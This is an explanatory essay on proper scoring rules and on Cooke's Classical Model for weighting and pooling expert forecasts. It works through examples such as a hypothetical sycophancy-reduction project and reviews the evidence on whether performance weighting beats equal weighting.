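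In other cases, accounting for distance gives odd scores. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises the CRPS for favouring outcomes near the forecast median, however little probability the forecaster put there. Suppose a research project will either work or fail, and an expert divides the probability equally between a reduction of 0 to 10% and one of 50 to 60%, spread evenly within each range. An outcome of 30%, which the expert considered impossible, gets a CRPS of 11.7. An outcome of 5%, in the middle of a range the expert considered likely, gets a worse score of 12.9. The rule is still proper, since no other report would have a better expected score given the expert's beliefs, but a single score can be misleading.

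Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A funder should therefore choose the rule before seeing any results. For a forecast given as three quantiles, the best choice is the weighted interval score, with a logarithmic score for any separate yes-or-no question, such as whether the method will fail completely.

### Honesty and quality

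Nane and Cooke object that a scoring rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality. They argue that rules for scoring one question at a time are generally unfit for evaluating or combining experts. In one of their examples, an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and lower interval scores are better. An expert who gives the correct 90% interval, 0.05 to 0.95, has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who gives an 80% interval expects 0.90, and one who gives a 2% interval expects 0.51. An expert who gives only the point 0.5, and wrongly claims it has a 40% chance of matching the outcome, also has a better expected score than the one who gives the correct 90% interval.

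But these experts are answering different questions. The stated level determines the multiplier 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval and only about 2 for a 2% interval, so the second expert pays about a tenth as much for a miss of the same size. If the organiser asks everyone for a 90% interval, the expected score for an interval from L to H is

(H − L) + 10 × (L² + (1 − H)²).

Raising L by a small amount d narrows the interval by d and adds about 20 × L × d to the expected penalty, so the best L is 0.05, where the two are equal. By symmetry, the best H is 0.95. The table compares the intervals' expected scores in Nane and Cooke's example with the expected scores the same intervals would get as answers to the 90% question.

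| Interval | Level the expert states | Expected score at that level | Expected score as a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0 to 0.9 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 80% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 2% | 0.51 | 4.82 |
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 40% | 0.83 | 5.00 |

Whether the 80% interval ranks above the 90% one also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Bracher and colleagues multiply each interval score by α/2 before combining levels, which doesn't change the best answer at any level. On that scale, the correct 90% interval scores 0.0475 and the correct 80% interval scores 0.09, so the 90% interval ranks higher.

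The example still matters when organisers let experts choose their own confidence level, as the four-step question does. If the organiser used the ordinary interval score at each expert's chosen level, experts could improve their scores by giving narrow ranges and claiming little confidence in them. An organiser who plans to score the answers should ask for fixed quantiles.

Nane and Cooke's coin example is harder to answer. An expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses. A 50% forecast gets the same score for heads or tails, so the expert scores the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Yet a fair coin would land heads 100 times in a row less than once in a million trillion trillion attempts. Someone who had forecast heads each time would have scored much better, but if nobody did, the average score doesn't show that anything is wrong. A calibration check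 on the whole set of tosses would, and Cooke's Classical Model includes a check of this kind.

In a third example, two forecasters each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated at every level from 5% to 95%. The second uses the same levels equally often, but it rains on only 1% of the days to which this forecaster gives 5% to 45%, and on 99% of the days given 55% to 95%. The second has a much better Brier score (0.18 against 0.34, on a scale from 0 to 2) because those forecasts separate wet days from dry ones almost perfectly. Nane and Cooke find this troubling because the second forecaster's percentages are so wrong. By their breakdown, about 0.16 of the second forecaster's score comes from miscalibration, so a user who learned from the record to read "45%" as 1% would have forecasts that score about 0.02. A user who took the 45% literally would greatly overestimate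 the chance of rain.

The objection is partly right, because a single score mixes calibration with sharpness. In the example of three forecasters, the enthusiast gave intervals 10 points wide and missed 13 outcomes out of 20, while the archivist gave intervals 60 points wide and missed two. If the archivist's misses average 10 points, the archivist's average interval score is 80. The enthusiast does better if the 13 misses average less than about 5.4 points. In that case the enthusiast knows something about the projects, and the funder should keep consulting the enthusiast but widen the intervals, which the score alone wouldn't show to be necessary.

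Scores also depend on units. In the sycophancy project, one percentage point is four answers out of the original 400, so A's interval score of 60 becomes 240 if the organiser measures the reduction in answers. An average over questions in different units would mostly reflect the questions with the largest numbers. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) recommends converting forecasts and outcomes to a suitable scale before scoring them. On a logarithmic scale, for example, errors count roughly as a fraction of the quantity. The score remains proper if the organiser fixes the conversion in advance, but dividing by the eventual outcome can make it improper. *Evolving with Open Worlds* avoids mixing units by comparing systems only within each question. Differences between logarithmic scores don't depend on units.

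Another limitation is that a good average score is weak evidence that an expert has given the right probability to a very large success or a catastrophe. This is because, as Waghmare and Ziegel report, for any distribution there is another with a different tail whose expected score is as close as one likes.

### What forecasters should hear back

A funder should give each forecaster both the average score and a separate account of calibration. Calibration and interval width are not enough to judge forecasts without the score. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts by each of three methods, and each method's 95% intervals contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average had a worse interval score (10.64) than a method whose intervals were about 6% wider (9.55). Its intervals were narrower on average because it shrank them to a single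 point when the outcome was most uncertain.

Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, show how to split an average interval score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving the same correct long-run interval every time. Discrimination is how much the forecaster could improve that score by telling cases apart, and miscalibration is how much the score worsens because the stated intervals are wrong. A perfectly calibrated archivist would have zero discrimination and zero miscalibration. Estimates of these parts from twenty outcomes would be very rough.

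Bracher and colleagues give a simpler breakdown that works with any number of outcomes. They divide the score into the width of the intervals, the penalties for outcomes below them and the penalties for outcomes above them. An overconfident forecaster will have narrow intervals and large penalties, and an overoptimistic one will get most of the penalties from outcomes below the intervals. The funder can also report how many outcomes fell in each range between quantiles, and the score that the archivist's fixed interval would have received on the same projects. If a forecaster can't beat that interval's score, reading the proposals hasn't improved the forecasts.

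One very large miss can dominate this feedback. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) notes that the standard proper rules for intervals measure widths and misses on the same scale, so an organiser can't reduce the penalty for distant misses without also changing how width counts. Showing the forecaster a score for each question is easier, and lets them see how each one affected the average.

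Explaining the formula in detail beforehand may do more harm than good. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020), in *Belief Elicitation*, tested a rule that gives people a better chance of winning a prize when their reports are more accurate and, in theory, makes honest reporting the best strategy. When the researchers gave participants clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of reports were false and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. The false reports tended towards the middle of the scale. Participants were most truthful when the researchers did not give them the numbers behind the incentives. A funder could tell experts in advance that they will do best by saying what they believe, and show them the calculations once the outcomes are known. This is true only if the score is all that the experts stand to gain, which may not be the case when their forecasts also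 help decide who gets funded.

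## How do seed questions turn into weights on experts?

After scoring several experts, a funder has to decide how much each one should influence the final forecast. Equal weighting takes a simple average of the experts' distributions. Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who did better on seed questions. The best-known version, Roger Cooke's Classical Model, multiplies each expert's calibration score, called statistical accuracy, by their informativeness score to get a weight.

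Suppose a funder asks Reviewers A and B for their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles on ten finished projects whose results neither has seen. These are the seed questions. The target question, whose answer nobody knows yet, is the sycophancy project. A gives 0, 15 and 60 for it, and B gives 30, 40 and 50.

### Statistical accuracy

Statistical accuracy builds on the calibration check described earlier, which counts how many outcomes fall in each of the four ranges set by an expert's quantiles. For a calibrated expert, the probabilities of these ranges are

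p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

The analyst divides each count by n, the number of seeds, to get the observed shares, s. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the gap between s and p by their relative information:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄).

A range with no outcomes adds nothing to the sum. The total is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as the differences between them increase.

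Even a calibrated expert will rarely match exactly, so the analyst needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. If the expert is calibrated and the outcomes are independent, 2n × I(s, p) approximately follows a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. (There are three because the four shares must add up to 1, so only three can vary freely.) Statistical accuracy is the chance that a calibrated expert would show a gap at least as large as the observed one:

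statistical accuracy = 1 − F₃(2n × I(s, p)),

where F₃ is the cumulative chi-square curve. A score near 1 means that the counts are close to what a calibrated expert would produce, and a score near 0 means that a calibrated expert would almost never do so badly.

Suppose A's ten outcomes fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 in the four ranges. Then

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044 (after rounding),

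For A, 2n × I is 0.89, which gives a statistical accuracy of 0.83. B's ten outcomes fall 4, 1, 2 and 3 across the four bins, so seven are outside B's 90% intervals. For B, I is 1.057 and 2n × I is 21.1, which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.0001.

The table shows the score for these and some other possible results on ten seeds.

| Outcomes in the four ranges | Description | Statistical accuracy |
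|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | Two misses, one at each end (Reviewer A) | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | No misses | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | Four misses, two at each end | 0.10 |
| 1, 9, 0, 0 | One miss, but every median too high | 0.003 |
| 4, 1, 2, 3 | Seven misses (Reviewer B) | 0.0001 |

The expert with counts of 1, 9, 0 and 0 shows why the model counts outcomes in four ranges instead of only counting misses. Nine of this expert's ten intervals contained the truth, which is the expected number, but every outcome was below the expert's median. A funder would want to know that the expert overestimated every outcome.

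Because the score tests all four ranges at once, some overconfident experts can also pass. An expert with two misses at each end scores 0.10, above the usual statistical threshold of 0.05, but would fail the earlier rule of distrusting anyone with four or more misses in ten.

Hanea and Nane point out that no one can score more than 0.83 on ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half an outcome in each outer range. A score of 1 requires at least 20 seeds. The chi-square curve is a rough approximation for so few questions. Adding up the exact probabilities would give A a score of 1 and B about 0.00003, so the approximation doesn't exaggerate A's success or B's failure.

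Hanea and Nane advise treating scores above about 0.05 as good and not reading much into the differences between them. They compare two experts who gave identical answers to ten seeds, except that one had four medians exactly equal to the truth. The model counts an exact hit as falling below the median, so this expert's counts became 1, 6, 2 and 1 and the score was 0.39 instead of 0.83. The weights still depend on these differences, so if two experts are equally informative, the model gives one who scores 0.39 about half the weight of one who scores 0.83.

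An overconfident expert can also outscore a calibrated one by luck, especially when there are few seed questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a calibrated expert and a severely overconfident one, whose 90% intervals contained only 60% of outcomes. The overconfident expert got the higher score 14% of the time with ten seed questions and 24% of the time with five.

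### Information

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with one spread evenly over the range of possible values. The analyst uses the same range for every expert, and for a seed question that range must also include the true answer. For the sycophancy project, the default range is still −6 to 66, or 72 points, because B's quantiles all lie between A's lowest and highest.

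Each expert's quantiles cut this range into four pieces. If r₁ to r₄ are the pieces' shares of the total length, the information score for the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

This is the same formula as before, except that it compares the expert's probabilities with each piece's share of the 72-point range. A's pieces are 6, 15, 45 and 6 points long, which gives a score of 0.15. B's are 36, 10, 10 and 16 points long, which gives a higher score of 0.87 because B puts 90% of the probability into 20 of the 72 points. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

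The score depends on how probability is spread within the interval as well as on the interval's width. For a question answered on a scale from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane find that an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 gets almost the same score as one who answers 40, 50 and 60. The first expert's interval is three times as wide, but 45% of the probability lies between 15 and 17.

An expert can get a high information score just by giving quantiles that are close together. The model limits this benefit by using a score that changes slowly. If B halved the interval for the sycophancy project, from 30–50 to 35–45, the information score would rise only from 0.87 to 1.47. The statistical accuracy score changes much faster. For an expert with two misses at each end, one more miss cuts it from 0.10 to about 0.014.

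### From scores to weights

An expert's weight before scaling is

w = statistical accuracy × information score, if statistical accuracy is at least α,

and zero otherwise. The cutoff, α, removes the influence of experts whose accuracy is too low. The analyst then divides each expert's w by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose that on the ten seeds A's average information score is 0.6 and B's is 1.5. Without a cutoff, A's w is 0.83 × 0.6 = 0.50 and B's is 0.0001 × 1.5 = 0.00015. B is two and a half times as informative but gets only 0.03% of the weight. To match A, B would need an information score more than 8,000 times as high as A's. Among the 322 experts in the older studies that Hanea and Nane plot, scores ranged only from 0.25 to 3.81, so in practice the information score matters mainly when experts have similar accuracy.

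Cooke's theory requires a positive cutoff but does not determine its value, so the analyst chooses it by trial. With a very low cutoff, everyone keeps some weight. Raising it drops the least accurate expert, then the next, until only the most accurate is left. At each step, the analyst combines the remaining experts' distributions and scores the combination on the seeds as if it were another expert. The analyst then picks the cutoff whose combination has the highest product of accuracy and information. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this idea to the statistician Simon French.

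This procedure can leave very few experts with any weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviews 45 early studies, and in 15 of them a single expert received all the weight. Cooke stresses that the other experts still matter, partly because their answers help set the range of possible values and partly because they show how much the result would change without the favoured expert. A funder who consults ten people but uses only one opinion may still have trouble explaining this to the other nine. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of these studies, prefers a cutoff low enough for everyone to keep some weight. Cooke says this isn't really consistent with the theory but has worked well.

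Cooke and Goossens reject the more direct approach of trying every set of weights and keeping the one that gives the best combination, because on real data those weights often don't reflect how well each expert did. An expert might get a large weight because their errors happened to cancel a colleague's. The formula also lets everyone agree on the method before seeing its result, which is central to what Cooke calls rational consensus. Experts don't have to adopt the combined distribution as their own opinion, but anyone who rejects it afterwards should be able to say what was wrong with the method.

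The weights can still be unstable. In a study of atmospheric dispersion with 8 experts and 23 seeds, one expert had 77% of the weight. When Cooke recalculated the weights after removing the seeds one at a time, this expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%. An organiser can run the same check and should be wary of a conclusion that depends on one seed.

### Global and item weights

The weights described so far are global, meaning each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights replace the average information score with the expert's information score on the question being answered. An expert who knows little about a project can then give a wide interval and lose influence on that project. According to Colson and Cooke, practitioners use item weights most often.

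For the sycophancy project, item weights would raise B's share only from 0.03% to 0.07%, because B's accuracy is poor. The choice between global and item weights matters more when experts have similar accuracy. If B were as accurate as A, B would get 71% of the weight under global weights and 85% under item weights. The extra influence would come entirely from B's narrow interval on this one project. That is reasonable if B knows when to be confident, but it could be harmful if B's narrowest intervals are the least reliable. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that item weights do better as experts receive more training.

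### Combining two reviewers

Once the analyst has the weights, the Classical Model combines the experts with a linear pool, a weighted average of their probabilities at each value of the outcome:

F(x) = w_A × F_A(x) + w_B × F_B(x).

Here F_A(x) and F_B(x) are the probabilities that A and B give to an outcome of x or less. A gives a 35% chance to a reduction above 30%, and B gives 95%. With equal weights, the pooled probability is (35% + 95%)/2 = 65%. With performance weights it is 35%, because B's contribution is too small to change the rounded result.

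Another common method, quantile averaging, averages the experts' answers at each quantile instead of their probabilities. The 5% quantile is (0 + 30)/2 = 15, the median is (15 + 40)/2 = 27.5, and the 95% quantile is (60 + 50)/2 = 55. Joining these points with straight lines gives a 46% chance of a reduction above 30%.

| Distribution | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile | Chance of a reduction below 10% | Chance of a reduction above 30% |
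|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0 | 15 | 60 | 35% | 35% |
| Reviewer B | 30 | 40 | 50 | 2% | 95% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 1 | 35 | 58 | 19% | 65% |
| Quantile averaging | 15 | 27.5 | 55 | 4% | 46% |
| Linear pool, performance weights | 0 | 15 | 60 | 35% | 35% |

A funder who wants at least an even chance of a reduction above 30% would support the project only if the analyst used the equal-weight pool. The methods also give different probabilities of failure. A sees a 35% chance of a reduction below 10%, and the equal-weight pool keeps about half of that. Quantile averaging lowers it to 4%, even though it weights A's and B's answers equally.

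The performance-weighted result rests on only ten seed questions. They are enough to show that B is badly overconfident, but not that A is right about sycophancy. Researchers have tested on dozens of panels whether such weights make forecasts more accurate on new questions.

### Why quantile averaging gives narrower distributions

The width of a quantile-averaged interval is the average of the experts' widths, however far apart their intervals are. A's interval is 60 points wide and B's is 20, so the combined interval is 40 points wide. If B had answered 70, 80 and 90, the combined interval would move but still be 40 points wide.

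Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, explains the narrowing in terms of probability densities, which give the amount of probability per point of the outcome. Let Q_A(r) be the value that A gives for the quantile at level r. Quantile averaging sets

Q(r) = (Q_A(r) + Q_B(r)) / 2.

The slope of a quantile curve is 1 divided by the density at that quantile, since outcomes are far apart where probability is thinly spread. If f and g are A's and B's densities at their own quantiles for level r, and h is the combined density at Q(r), taking slopes on both sides gives

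1/h = (1/f + 1/g) / 2, so h = 2 / (1/f + 1/g).

This is the harmonic mean of f and g, which is always closer to the smaller number than the ordinary average is. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is about 0.02, while their average is 0.5.

In the tails, this means that one expert's confidence can override another's doubt. B spreads its lowest 5% of probability over the 36 points from −6 to 30, a density of 0.0014 per point. A's lowest 5% has a density of 0.0083, six times as high. The quantile average has the harmonic mean of these densities, 0.0024, from −6 to 15. The equal-weight pool keeps half of the probability that A puts between 0 and 15, so its density there is 0.0157, more than six times that of the quantile average.

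The variance, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, shows the same pattern. Cooke proves that

variance of equal-weight pool ≥ average of the experts' variances ≥ variance of quantile average.

The pool's variance equals the experts' average variance plus the variance of their means, so disagreement between the means always increases it. For A and B, the average variance is 246. Their means are about 23 and 40, and the variance of those means is 66, so the pool's variance is 312. The quantile average has a variance of only 205.

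Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, regard the quantile average's narrower distribution as a possible advantage. They show that averaging quantiles always gives the same mean as averaging probabilities, about 31 for A and B. On professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, quantile averaging did better both when the probability average was underconfident and when it was overconfident.

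The linear pool can be too wide. Suppose two thermometers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, and they read 20 and 30. The equal-weight pool has a standard deviation of about 7 degrees, so the second reading has made the forecast less certain. Quantile averaging gives 5 degrees. The correct standard deviation is about 3.5 degrees if nothing else is known about the temperature. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, also note that the linear pool can spread probability too widely. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each value instead of the mean, and reports better calibration when the experts are independent and well calibrated.

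Those conditions rarely hold for expert panels, whose members are usually overconfident and often share mistakes. When Cooke applied quantile averaging to 49 panels, its statistical accuracy was below 0.05 in 28 of them, compared with two for the equal-weight linear pool. Quantile averaging may have done better on the economists' forecasts because they concerned familiar quantities and everyone could see the same published data. Experts on a new research method may disagree because they have different theories about whether it will work. If one is sure that the reduction will be between 0 and 10% and another is sure that it will be between 50 and 60%, quantile averaging predicts 25 to 35%, which both consider impossible. The linear pool keeps both possibilities and is the safer default for a funder.

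Quantile averaging is better than linear pooling for interpolating between forecasts of two different quantities. In Cooke's example, experts estimate how widely a plume of pollution will have spread 10 and 20 kilometres downwind, and the analyst needs an estimate for 15 kilometres. The plume's width and the uncertainty about it both grow with distance, so the estimate for 15 kilometres should be less uncertain than the one for 20. A linear pool of the two distributions could be more uncertain than the forecast for 20 kilometres, but quantile averaging avoids this problem.

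### Do the weights reward honest answers?

The weights should make honesty an expert's best strategy, as a proper scoring rule does. Otherwise, experts could gain influence by misreporting their beliefs. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked whether the Classical Model gives experts a positive incentive to report honestly on each question.

Cooke replied that rewarding individual answers and getting a good combination are different goals. He illustrated this with the two rain forecasters described earlier, where the one with wildly wrong percentages got the better Brier score. Cooke's model is proper in a more limited sense, concerning long-run frequencies over a whole set of questions.

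Cooke and Goossens explain the property with a thought experiment. An expert gives three values for each of many questions, and then learns how the model works. The expert can't change the values, but can change the percentages attached to them. The expert gets the highest expected weight by choosing the percentages that match their real beliefs. If B comes to believe that outcomes fall in the four ranges 40%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, as they did on the seeds, B should relabel the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles as 40%, 50% and 70%.

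Cooke's proof relies on how scores behave as the number of questions grows. If the percentages are right, statistical accuracy becomes evenly spread between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5 (slightly less with a cutoff, which turns the lowest scores into zeros). If they are wrong, the observed shares settle at a fixed distance from the stated ones, so 2n × I keeps growing with n and accuracy falls towards zero. Multiplying by the information score doesn't change this result as long as that score stays within fixed limits. The cutoff also prevents an expert who falls below it from making up for poor accuracy with extremely narrow distributions.

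This answers a different question from Clemen's. Real experts are given fixed percentages and choose a value for each, rather than assigning percentages to fixed values, and they typically answer only about ten seed questions. Statistical accuracy depends only on how many outcomes fall in each range, so an expert who can control those counts can score well without answering any question honestly.

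Suppose all ten seeds ask for percentages, and an expert knows only that each true answer is between 5% and 95%. The expert could answer as follows.

| Number of questions | Quantiles given | Where the outcome must fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95, 97, 99 | Below the 5% quantile |
| 4 | 1, 95, 99 | Between the 5% quantile and the median |
| 4 | 1, 5, 99 | Between the median and the 95% quantile |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5 | Above the 95% quantile |

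The counts are certain to be 1, 4, 4 and 1, which gives the highest possible accuracy, 0.83. A perfectly calibrated, honest expert would get those counts less than 3% of the time. The information score is also high, averaging 1.28 for questions with a range of 0 to 100, because each answer puts at least 45% of the probability on a few points at the edge of the scale. The expert's w is therefore 0.83 × 1.28 = 1.06, about twice A's 0.50. This expert has shown no knowledge of the subject but would get 68% of the weight in a panel with A, whatever they then forecast for the sycophancy project.

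An analyst would probably notice an answer such as 95, 97 and 99, especially since organisers of these studies also record the experts' reasons. A milder version would be harder to detect. A cautious expert who is confident that all ten honest intervals contain the truth, with five outcomes on each side of the median, expects an accuracy of 0.55. Deliberately setting one interval too high and another too low would raise it to 0.83. The organiser can make this harder by mixing seeds with target questions, but Hanea and Nane warn that experts will recognise some seeds about past events.

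Experts may care about their share of the weight as well as their own score. A colleague's score affects that share, and the cutoff can give all the weight to one person, so the process can resemble a contest. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues examined contests in which the forecaster with the highest total score wins. They proved that no number of questions guarantees that contestants will be even roughly honest, although many people had assumed that enough questions would. Their result concerns a different scoring system, but it shows that a rule can reward honesty when each person is scored alone and stop doing so when the scores are compared.

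Clemen's objection is therefore mathematically correct. In *Building on Foundations* (2021), an interview about the model's history, Cooke describes Clemen's critique as perhaps the most productive research to follow the publication of his data. How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether experts have a reason to seek influence. A researcher whose field is competing for grants may have much more to gain from a larger weight than a volcanologist advising on an eruption.

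A funder can guard against the problem by also calculating a proper score for each seed question. If the true answer to the first question in the table were 50%, the answer of 95, 97 and 99 would have an interval score of 4 + 20 × 45 = 904, compared with 60 for an honest interval 60 points wide that contained the truth. An expert with excellent statistical accuracy but much worse interval scores than the rest of the panel should have to explain their answers before the funder uses the weights.

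## Does performance weighting improve accuracy?

Performance weighting takes more work than a simple average, because someone has to find good seed questions and every expert has to answer them. The extra work is worthwhile only if the weighted distribution does better than the simple average on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In most tests it does, but mainly because it is narrower, and most of the favourable tests come from Cooke and people who have worked with him.

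### Scoring the method on its own seed questions

The easiest test scores both combinations on the seed questions that determined the weights. Colson and Cooke did this for their 33 studies, using the product of statistical accuracy and information as the score. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them, and its score was on average 3.4 times as high. (This average and the other average ratios below are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme cases.)

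This result proves little, because the analyst chooses the cutoff that gives the highest score on those same questions. Suppose all ten members of a panel are equally overconfident, with 90% intervals that contain only 60% of outcomes. In Cooke's simulations, an expert like this had a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 for statistical accuracy on ten seeds. Four or five panel members would therefore look acceptable by luck and receive almost all the weight. Their combined forecast would probably score well on the ten seeds, but we would have no reason to trust it more than the rest of the panel on a new question.

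Colson and Cooke also weighted the experts by their scores without searching for the best cutoff. Equal weighting then scored higher in six of the 33 studies instead of one, so five of performance weighting's 32 wins depended on the search.

### Holding some questions back

The answers to target questions rarely become known, so researchers set the weights using some of the seed questions and score both combinations on the rest.

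Clemen held back one seed at a time in 14 studies. Performance weighting did better in nine, a result at least that favourable being expected about 21% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the test on more of the early studies. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but in 2009 they found no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those in the original analysis, so software errors may have affected these results.

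Cooke objects that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. In his example, one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another always gives it 20%. The analyst weights each expert in proportion to the probability that the expert gave to the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails the experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and the combined chance of heads is 50%. Now the analyst removes one tail and recalculates. The first expert did badly on that toss, so without it this expert looks 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as good as the other. The combined chance of heads becomes

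4/5 × 0.8 + 1/5 × 0.2 = 0.68,

which leaves only 0.32 for the tail that the analyst removed. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so performance weighting gives every removed toss a probability of 0.32, while equal weighting gives it 0.50. Over ten tosses, the probability that performance weighting gives to the whole sequence is only (0.32/0.50)¹⁰, or about 1%, of the probability that equal weighting gives. Yet the two methods agree exactly when nobody removes anything.

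The example depends on the even split between heads and tails. If the coin had landed heads seven times and tails three times, the same calculation would favour performance weighting by a factor of 1.6. When tosses are independent, the other nine contain no information about the one removed, so over many samples the test fairly measures how well weights based on nine tosses predict the tenth. Cooke's objection is stronger against the Classical Model's own score, because statistical accuracy describes a whole set of forecasts, and in this test every forecast in the set comes from different weights. The early tests are therefore weak evidence for either side.

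Later tests held back several questions at once. Cooke split the seeds of 13 large studies in half, set the weights on each half and tested them on the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the seeds, equal or not, in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better overall in 45 of them.

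Colson and Cooke then applied a corrected version of Eggstaff's software to their 33 studies. The table shows how the result changed with the share of seeds they used to set the weights.

| Seeds used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weighting won (of 33) | Average ratio of its score to equal weighting's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| All, with scoring on the same seeds | 32 | 3.36 |

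Most of the apparent advantage disappears on new questions, but some remains. Colson and Cooke base their main conclusion on the split that uses 80% of the seeds to set the weights, because the weights are then fairly stable and close to those the real study would use. Performance weighting won 26 times at that split. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would occur only about 0.1% of the time. Four years earlier, however, Cooke had recommended using fewer than half the seeds to set the weights and keeping at least eight for the test. With 20% of the seeds setting the weights, performance weighting won 19 times, and the corresponding probability is 24%. Performance weighting was ahead at every split they tried, so the choice of split affects the strength of the evidence more than its direction.

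Cooke and colleagues later extended the 80% test to 49 studies. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of them, which would almost never happen by chance. On average, its score was 1.63 times as high.

### Narrower intervals that miss more often

Performance weighting had a higher product of accuracy and information only because its information score was higher. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, its average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Colson and Cooke found that its information score was about twice as high. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the information score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% interval.

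Cooke and colleagues conclude that performance weighting makes distributions much more informative without sacrificing statistical accuracy. But the difference between accuracy scores of 0.54 and 0.43 may matter more than it seems. In a study with ten seed questions, each test uses only two of them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.56 on such tests, while one whose 90% intervals miss a quarter of the time, equally often at each end, would average about 0.44. The performance-weighted intervals might therefore miss more than twice as often as they should.

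The interval score shows when this trade is worthwhile. Suppose equal weighting gives the sycophancy project an interval 60 points wide with a 12% chance of missing, and performance weighting gives one 30 points wide with a 25% chance. If a miss is d points on average under either method, the expected scores are

equal weighting: 60 + 20 × 0.12 × d

performance weighting: 30 + 20 × 0.25 × d.

Performance weighting is preferable if the outcomes that fall outside its intervals miss them by less than about 11.5 points on average. A funder choosing between ordinary projects might then gladly accept the narrower intervals. Someone estimating the chance of a disaster should be more reluctant, because the outcomes outside the interval matter most.

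A single study can't show whether its performance weights made calibration worse. Cooke calculates that it would take about 90 studies with ten seed questions each to distinguish a perfectly calibrated combination from one whose 90% intervals contain 80% of outcomes.

Performance weighting also helps more when the panel includes at least one statistically accurate expert. In the 49 studies, its score averaged 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was below 0.5. The number of experts and the number of seeds made less difference. In one of the 33 earlier studies, labelled San Diego, the top-scoring expert had a statistical accuracy of only 0.03, and equal weighting scored higher than performance weighting at every split.

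Even when the method works on average, the weights in a particular study may be close to arbitrary. For the 2018 ice-sheet study, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible group of 13 of the 16 seeds. Only eight of the 20 experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on the three seeds left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests support the method but not any specific set of weights.

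### Do experts really differ in skill?

If differences in seed scores were only luck, weights based on them would be useless. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each of the 49 panels. For each question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to imaginary experts, so one imaginary expert might have Alice's answer to the first question and Bob's to the second. They did this 1,000 times per panel and compared the real experts' scores with the imaginary experts' scores. If the experts were equally skilled, shuffling would make no systematic difference to the scores.

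In 20 of the 49 panels, the real experts' average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck would produce this result in only two or three panels. Shuffling lowers the average because it spreads the misses more evenly among the experts. Statistical accuracy drops so steeply with each extra miss that a panel in which some experts rarely miss and others miss constantly has a higher average than one in which everyone misses fairly often. Cooke and colleagues estimate that experts may be equally skilled in about a fifth of panels.

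Shuffling reproduced the lowest scores less often than the highest. This suggests that seed questions are better for identifying experts to ignore than for finding the single best one. A cautious funder could therefore remove the worst performers and weight the rest equally.

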